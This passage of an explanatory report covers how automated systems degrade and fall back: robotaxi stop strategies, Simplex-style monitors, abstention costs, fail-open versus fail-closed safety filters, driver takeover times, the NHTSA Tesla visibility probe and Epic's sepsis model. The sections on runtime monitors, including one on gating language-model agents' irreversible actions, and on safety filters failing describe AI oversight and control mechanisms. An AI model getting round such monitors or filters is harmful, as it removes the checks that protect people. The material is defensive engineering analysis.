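| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
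|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless malfunction | Finishes its shift, then goes for service |
| DS2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then returns to base |
| DS3 | A malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses a backup to slow down gradually and steer away from junctions and other high-risk places |
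| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

A car that has lost more capability stops in a worse place. A DS5 car stops in traffic because it can't do anything better. The scale works only for faults that the car detects, so a car with a fault it doesn't detect would keep driving as if nothing were wrong.

### Redundant sensors and shared causes

Engineers often make a system fail-operational by giving it several sensors and letting them vote. If each of three sensors gives a wrong reading 1% of the time, and their faults are independent, at least two are wrong in only 0.03% of readings:

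3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If a shared cause, such as ice or low sun, also makes all three sensors wrong at once in one reading per thousand, the majority is wrong in about 0.13% of readings, mostly because of that shared cause. Two more sensors would cut the share caused by independent errors to about 0.001% of readings, but the total would still be just over 0.1%.

When sensors fail from a shared cause, voting among them can also exclude the only one that works. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measured a Lufthansa Airbus's angle to the airflow froze in nearly the same position as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. Because the two agreed, the flight computers relied on them and put the nose down. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and later disabled the automatic protection that had put the nose down.

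Learned models can fail from a shared cause that doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs may misread the same glare, even if they run on separate computers. Singh and colleagues therefore wanted their image checker to wait for two detectors of different design. The same fault can also affect a fallback, as Cloudflare found when its older routing software received the same bad file as the newer version.

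### Handing control to a simpler controller

Another design pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one. Sha (2001) describes this as the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller of its own and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. With a learned controller, the design works like this:

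1. Engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always bring the system to safety. These are the recoverable states.
2. The learned controller runs the system. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the system could leave the recoverable states before the next check.
3. If it could, the monitor gives control to the simple controller immediately.
4. The monitor returns control only when the system is well inside the recoverable states, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

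Consider a car approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second. The simple controller does nothing except brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is:

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 8 metres before it starts to brake. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller at 48 metres. If it waits until the learned controller has clearly made a mistake, at 35 metres for example, the simple controller can no longer prevent the crash.

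The main advantage of this design is that nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller. But the proof about the simple controller depends on assumptions. If rain cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 75 metres to stop, and a monitor that still uses the dry-road figure will switch 27 metres too late. The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same faulty camera as the learned controller, both will use the wrong distance.

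The method suits machines that move in ways engineers can calculate. Nobody can list all the recoverable states of a language-model agent, but an operator can approximate them by letting the agent read and draft freely while requiring separate approval for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

### Narrowing the permitted conditions

A monitor acts within fractions of a second, but an operator can reduce the risk in advance by narrowing the conditions in which the system may run. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For a robotaxi, they include road types, weather and area.

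Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, switched to a reduced service in November 2026. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways, it stopped freeway rides in every city that had them but continued rides on city streets. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of its cars had driven into a construction zone and another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Stopping only freeway rides made sense because the known problem was on freeways, although construction workers and police also stop traffic on city streets.

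Waymo had more difficulty keeping its cars out of floods. In May 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened their weather limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, after a software update. When heavy rain hit San Francisco on 18 November, cars stopped in the water or in front of it and blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

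If a car detects that it has left its permitted conditions, it has to stop wherever it is. The operator can avoid that by pausing service before forecast bad weather. Five days later, before the next storms, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. and told riders it would return gradually as the weather improved. Waymo lost some trips that its cars might have completed safely, but it had no cars in service to get stuck.

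### Abstaining on the hard cases

A model that makes separate predictions can stop for one case and continue with the next. This is called abstention. Chow (1970) worked out when to do it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Let p be the probability of the model's most likely answer, c the cost of an error and r the cost of passing the case to someone else. Answering costs (1 − p) × c on average, so the model should abstain when:

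1 − p > r/c

For the insurer in the earlier example, an error costs $500 and manual sorting costs $55 per claim, including the cost of staff errors. The model should therefore hand any claim to staff if it has more than an 11% chance of getting it wrong ($55 / $500). This is the same limit the insurer used earlier for the whole model, applied here to each claim.

After the severe decline, the model was wrong about 14% of claims, and the insurer would have done better to switch to its staff. But the errors may not be spread evenly. The table shows one possible distribution across 1,000 claims.

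| Claims | Model's chance of error | Cost if the model decides | Cost if staff decide | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5% | $17,500 | $38,500 | Model |
| 200 | 30% | $30,000 | $11,000 | Staff |
| 100 | 45% | $22,500 | $5,500 | Staff |

Using the degraded model alone would cost $70,000, and using staff alone would cost $55,000. If the model abstains on the 300 harder claims and staff handle them, the total is $34,000, close to the $30,000 that the model cost before it degraded.

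The saving depends on the model's probabilities still being accurate, and degradation often makes them inaccurate. If the 700 "easy" claims have a 15% error rate, the total rises to $69,000, and the insurer would have done better to have staff handle every claim. An operator should therefore check a random sample of the cases the model decided itself, as well as the cases it passed on.

Abstention also requires people to handle the extra cases. If the model normally refers 10% of claims to staff and a fault raises that to 30%, the staff have three times as many claims to handle and may make more mistakes.

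### When the safeguard itself fails

Many services put a separate check between the model and the user, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. If the check breaks, the service can either continue without it (failing open) or refuse requests until the check works again (failing closed).

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests an hour, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and its filter stops working for an hour. If the service fails open, accepting every request, it lets through 100 harmful ones, whereas if it fails closed, refusing every request, it turns away 99,900 legitimate ones. The operator should fail open only if accepting one harmful request does less damage than refusing 999 legitimate ones. That may hold for mild insults but not for instructions that could get someone killed. The operator could also keep the service running for simple questions while refusing any request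 that sends money or changes a file.

Two earlier cases show the drawbacks of failing closed and failing open. Cloudflare's newer machines failed closed, so a fault in a protective feature took working websites offline. The early version of Singh and colleagues' image checker failed open, because it counted files it couldn't read as genuine.

Failing open is dangerous because few users notice a missing filter, whereas they complain at once when a service refuses them. An operator that chooses to fail open needs an alarm on the filter itself and a limit on how long the service may run without it.

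### Models that adjust themselves while running

Unlike restricting the system, test-time adaptation tries to improve the system's model during use, by adjusting it to incoming unlabeled cases.

The simplest methods update the averages inside a neural network. Many networks rescale their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, both calculated during training. If a camera's images become uniformly darker, recalculating these figures from recent images can cancel much of the change. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) also adjusts a small number of the network's weights to reduce the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

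entropy = −Σ p ln(p)

A prediction split 60/40 between two answers has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90/10 has an entropy of 0.33. Reducing a model's entropy makes its predictions more confident. This helps if most of its initial predictions are right, because the clear cases then shift the doubtful ones towards the correct answer.

If many guesses are wrong, the same process reinforces the mistakes. A model can reach zero entropy, the lowest possible, by giving everyone the same diagnosis with complete certainty.

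An unusual mix of cases can also cause errors. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in healthy patients and 10 in sick ones, and the model treats anyone above the overall average as sick. With equal numbers of each, that average is 5. During an outbreak, 90% of patients are sick and the average rises to 9. A model that adapts to the new average would call a sick patient with a value of 8.5 healthy, while the original model would have classified that patient correctly.

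In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues ran adaptive image models through a long series of slowly changing corruptions. All but one of the leading adaptation methods eventually performed worse than a model that didn't adapt. The methods that failed included some designed to prevent this decline. The researchers found that resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked as well as the best existing methods or better.

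In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) treat adaptation as a temporary measure and add a monitor to detect when it has stopped working. They extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking to work when the model keeps changing and labels are missing. When the estimated performance crosses a set limit, an alarm signals the operator to take the model offline and retrain it.

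Like every method without labels, adaptation by entropy reduction needs a substitute for the true error. The model's confidence is a risky substitute because entropy reduction raises it whether or not the answers improve. As a safeguard, an operator can keep an unadapted copy of the model and regularly compare the two on a few cases with true labels. If the adapted model does worse, the operator can return to the copy.

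### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

A driverless car's last resort is usually to stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. A person or the automated system brings the vehicle to this state to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the fault, the car may stop in its lane or drive to the roadside first. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which may still be high.

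Cruise's filing shows how trying to reach such a condition can cause an injury. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

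The software then had to select either an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", which was meant for less serious collisions and would take the car out of the way of traffic. The choice depended on where the impact had been. The car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. It classified the crash as a side impact and selected the outermost lane stop.

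The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again almost immediately. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the location. The car reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

A monitor for mechanical faults ended the manoeuvre. With the pedestrian under the car, one rear wheel turned differently from the others. After 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop, and it came to rest three seconds later. A camera on the left side had shown her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

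Exponent found no hardware or software fault, in the maintenance sense, that had contributed to the crash, and the car hadn't been in a degraded state beforehand. The failure was in the car's response to the collision. The car's designers had good reason to move it out of traffic after a minor bump, because other drivers may hit a car that stops in a lane. But the software turned poor information about the pedestrian's position into a definite answer and acted on it. When a car has detected a collision but lost track of what it hit, staying still is usually safer, because blocking a lane does much less harm than driving with someone underneath. Exponent compared the car with an attentive driver, who would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

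Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff showed regulators a video of the crash, in some meetings over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, found no proof that staff meant to mislead anyone. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

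### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Stopping can also do harm when the car's software judges its surroundings correctly. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

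Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to a city supervisor quoted by The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", but the number of cars was probably smaller because one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

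The confirmation check was a safeguard that failed closed, but like any system that abstains and asks for help, it could send requests faster than people could answer them. At a hearing covered by CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, Waymo said that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its whole global fleet. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. At 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes. Waymo hasn't published its request rate, but any fixed team has such a limit, and a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to need help at the same time.

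Waymo was also slow to withdraw the fleet. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the company was still serving the city at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. City officials had trouble reaching the company that evening, and Waymo later accepted full responsibility for that.

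Experts disagreed about the cause and the remedy. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophes, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that regulators had created the problem by requiring a mobile connection, and that the cars could have pulled over without one.

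They partly have different failures in mind. CBS News says the cars lost their connection when the mobile network went down, while Waymo blames the backlog. More staff would help with a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them. In either case, a car that gets no answer needs to be able to do something safe on its own, such as leave the intersection and park.

Waymo chose to make its cars rely less on confirmation from remote workers, and said it would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". The 7,000 crossings support this decision less than they appear to, because Waymo doesn't say how many a remote worker had approved. The company introduced the check as a precaution in its early days, and removing it could reduce street blockages but cause collisions.

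The cars also cannot solve the problem individually. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone then has to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car independently.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

A similar failure hit Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A screen in one car showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both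 sides.

Baidu still hadn't explained the cause 100 days later, when 凤凰网 published the column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The column says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also says several following cars ran into them and one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. If the column is right, the response was far more drastic than the fault required. Cruise's scale reserved a stop in the lane for a car that had lost its whole main driving system, whereas a car that has only lost its connection may still be able to drive to the roadside. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection themselves.

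All the cars relied on the same platform, so they stopped together. Other drivers can usually get around one car stopped in a lane, but a hundred stopped cars can block the roads that recovery crews need. An operator could reduce this risk by dividing the fleet between independent platforms and testing what happens when a whole platform goes offline.

A system can wait only for a limited time. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports on Waymo cars that failed in holiday traffic. An electric car stuck in a jam keeps using power for its computers and air conditioning, and once the battery is empty, it can no longer pull over when the road clears.

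Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After the Wuhan failure, China suspended new permits for driverless cars and halted Baidu's service in the city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers in early July. The authorities began allowing robotaxis again later that month, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

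## Can a driver take over in time when a car's cameras are impaired?

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so it has to get itself to safety when it can't keep driving. Most other cars with automated steering and braking rely on the driver. A Level 2 system controls the car's speed and steering while the driver watches the road and stays responsible for safety. With a Level 3 system, the driver can do something else until the car asks them to take over.

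Low sun, fog or dust can impair the cameras of either kind of car. The driver then needs time to notice the problem, understand it and act, but much of the available time may pass before the system detects the impairment.

### From glare to braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when low sun blinds its cameras, and a lorry is stopped in the lane 250 metres ahead. The table shows one possible handover, in which the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

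| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| System recognises the glare | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| System warns the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver understands the warning | 1.7 s | 51 m |
| Driver moves a foot to the brake | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 10.2 s | 231 m |

The car stops 19 metres short of the lorry. If the system takes one second longer to recognise the glare, the car hits the lorry at about 41 km/h, and with a two-second delay it hits at about 80 km/h. Small delays matter this much because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

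Warnings can come far too late in real cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. When the cars left their lane, they had warned the driver to take over only about half a second beforehand.

### How long drivers take

The driver in the example takes 2.7 seconds to respond, which is about average in published experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used driving simulators. Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no warning, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

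According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) notes that no other average was above 8.7 seconds. The 2025 review also cites an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. It finds no agreement on one figure for all situations.

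Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A long takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was in no hurry.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), which shares two authors with the meta-analysis, warns that individual drivers could take much longer and that collisions are outliers. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 6 seconds instead of 2.7 travels about 100 metres further before braking.

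Conditions that impair a car's cameras may also impair the driver's view. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment with 30 people, whose average reaction time was 3.12 seconds. How far they could see had no significant effect on their reaction time. But a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 94 metres in that time. If the driver can see only 100 metres ahead, a warning given when an obstacle first comes into view would be too late.

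The danger can also increase after the driver takes control. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Wang and Zhou assembled recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off, and calculated the time to collision in each. This is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 40-metre gap that shrinks by 10 metres per second gives 4 seconds.

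In 78.5% of cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The gap was already shrinking when the drivers took over, so they didn't necessarily make things worse. But takeover time ends with the driver's first action, so it leaves out part of the period in which a crash can happen.

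### Distraction and uneventful driving

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond when they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already faced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect.

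In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no other task put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds, while those doing things such as watching videos or reading news took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds on average. The distracted drivers also needed at least half a second more to bring the car back to a safe position. According to one earlier review in the meta-analysis, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested allowing 10. At motorway speed, a car travels 210 to 300 metres in that time.

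Drivers can also lose track of the traffic because the car is doing the driving, according to *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine trips smoothly, which researchers call automation complacency. Simulator studies probably understate this effect, because participants know that researchers are watching them. The finding that practice helps also suggests that a driver's first takeover after months of trouble-free driving may be slower than usual.

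An extreme case may have occurred on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Tesla's driver-assistance system on, but according to Digital Trends, they had not independently confirmed that the system was active.

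Without a warning, a driver has to tell from the car's behaviour that something is wrong. Someone who sees a stopped lorry may expect the car to brake, as it usually does, and lose a second or two waiting. Wang and Zhou found some evidence that drivers react to such cues. They built a model of how people brake and found that a takeover was more likely when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted.

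### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see properly.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

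By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine incidents, still with one death. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as the degradation detection system's failure, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In 2024, the agency had described the problem more broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

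In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes where the system didn't detect the impairment or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. An earlier warning helps only if the driver still has time to act, so the update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes.

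The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. No one can calculate a crash rate for these conditions without also knowing how often FSD drove safely through glare, fog or dust.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The agency raised concerns about both the original and the updated detection system, and planned to examine six more incidents that might be related. An engineering analysis is a more detailed stage of investigation and doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, if NHTSA finds a safety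 defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would consider whether the agency should force one.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), one of them divides the handover into intervals much like those in the earlier table. For each type and severity of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, the agency wants to know the time between:

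- the obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it
- the system recognising it and deciding whether to stay engaged
- the first detection and any alert to the driver
- the alert and the system disengaging

NHTSA also asked whether the car slows down, brakes or steers at or before disengagement, and which conditions the system can't recognise. For each crash, it wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. These figures could show whether a warning came late because the system was slow to recognise the problem or because it was slow to warn the driver after recognising it.

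NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and to provide any tests of how the change affected drivers. Drivers generally respond faster to warnings with sound, so removing the chime could have lengthened takeover times. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as reducing unnecessary alarms that drivers learn to ignore. The agency also requested counts of correct and false detections, and asked whether changes to prevent needless braking had caused the system to miss more real problems.

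The agency is also concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It listed 15 public claims and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said FSD "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla had to answer most of the requests, including the one about recognition and warning times, by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight others to 23 September. After the Fairfield crash in October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way, and NHTSA has announced no recall or defect finding in the case.

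### Tesla's position

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a technique called direct photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that ordinary processing discards, but not where glare has saturated the sensor. Fog and dust are different problems because they block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

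NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the feature, its test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that use it. It has also asked whether the car in each crash had the feature and whether the feature would have helped.

Tesla has also defended its decision to stop using radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk argued that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse, and that people drive with their eyes. Jalopnik replies that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar. Even if the system couldn't tell which sensor to trust, a disagreement between them would reveal a problem. The regulator has requested material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

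Tesla argues more broadly that FSD reduces crashes. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports company figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with about 2.1 million when people drove Teslas manually with active safety features. This comparison is fairer than Tesla's usual one with the US average of about 699,000 miles, but drivers may choose to use FSD on easier trips. The figures also combine clear weather with poor visibility, so FSD could have fewer crashes overall and still warn drivers too late in fog.

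### How early the system has to recognise the problem

In the example with the lorry, the car needs 75 of the 250 metres to brake and covers the other 175 in 5.8 seconds. Allowing 2.7 seconds for the driver to respond and 0.5 for the warning leaves the system about 2.6 seconds to recognise the glare. If it takes longer, even a driver who responds at the average speed will hit the lorry.

If a distracted driver needs 7 seconds to take over, the car will hit the lorry even if the system detects the glare and warns the driver instantly. A human fallback therefore depends on both early detection and a driver who is ready to respond. Instructions that require the driver to pay attention don't guarantee that the driver will be ready.

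Slowing down as soon as visibility gets worse gives both the system and the driver more time. A car already travelling at 20 metres per second would need only 33 metres to brake, so it would have 10.8 seconds before it had to start braking. The distracted driver could stop in time if the system recognised the problem and warned them within 3.8 seconds.

To gain that time, the system has to act before it has confirmed that the cameras are impaired, so it will sometimes slow down unnecessarily. Slowing gently may add only a few seconds to the trip, but braking suddenly can cause a rear-end crash. Frequent false warnings could also make drivers slower to respond to a real one.

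## Why do operators keep using models that have declined, and what has it cost?

A hospital or company that runs a declining model usually has weeks or months to act, yet it may still leave the model in use. Some operators don't know about the decline, while others know that something is wrong and carry on, sometimes for good reasons.

### Michigan turns off its sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, which supplies hospitals with medical-records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital used these scores to alert its staff. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned the alerts off because nurses had reported that there were too many.

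Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame drift. They write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a form of concept shift. A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. One co-author chairs the hospital committee that made the decision.

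The evidence that the model sent more alerts is stronger than the evidence that it became less accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
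| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer of their healthier patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients who did only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from extra alerts, about 17 more per hospital per day.

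Those extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues' count supports the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts, but they didn't measure the model's accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether it had declined. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources, and that hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial sepsis.

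The nurses noticed the problem quickly, but an automatic count might have been slightly faster. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10%, so an alarm set to go off when the average for the 24 hospitals passed 12% would have sounded about a week before Michigan's pause.

### The model was weak before the pandemic

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the same model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They report that it scored 0.63 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%.

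About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, and in most of those cases staff had already given antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

The data end before the pandemic began, so COVID-19 can't explain these results. According to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Epic had reported a ranking score between 0.76 and 0.83. If the hospital approved the model based on those figures, it never performed as intended.

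The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a correct prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study says Epic's own analysis isn't wrong but uses a different definition of the onset of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not meaningful to patients.

Other hospitals got very different results. The meta-analysis gives a combined score of 0.65, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients to know whether it works there.

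### More than 100 organisations still used it in 2025

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that the newer version did better in all four.

| | Original version | Second version |
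|---|---|---|
| Score for ranking patients by risk | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row compares the versions when both are set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. In the health systems with the lowest figures, staff using the original version would have to check about 14 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with about 8 using the new version.

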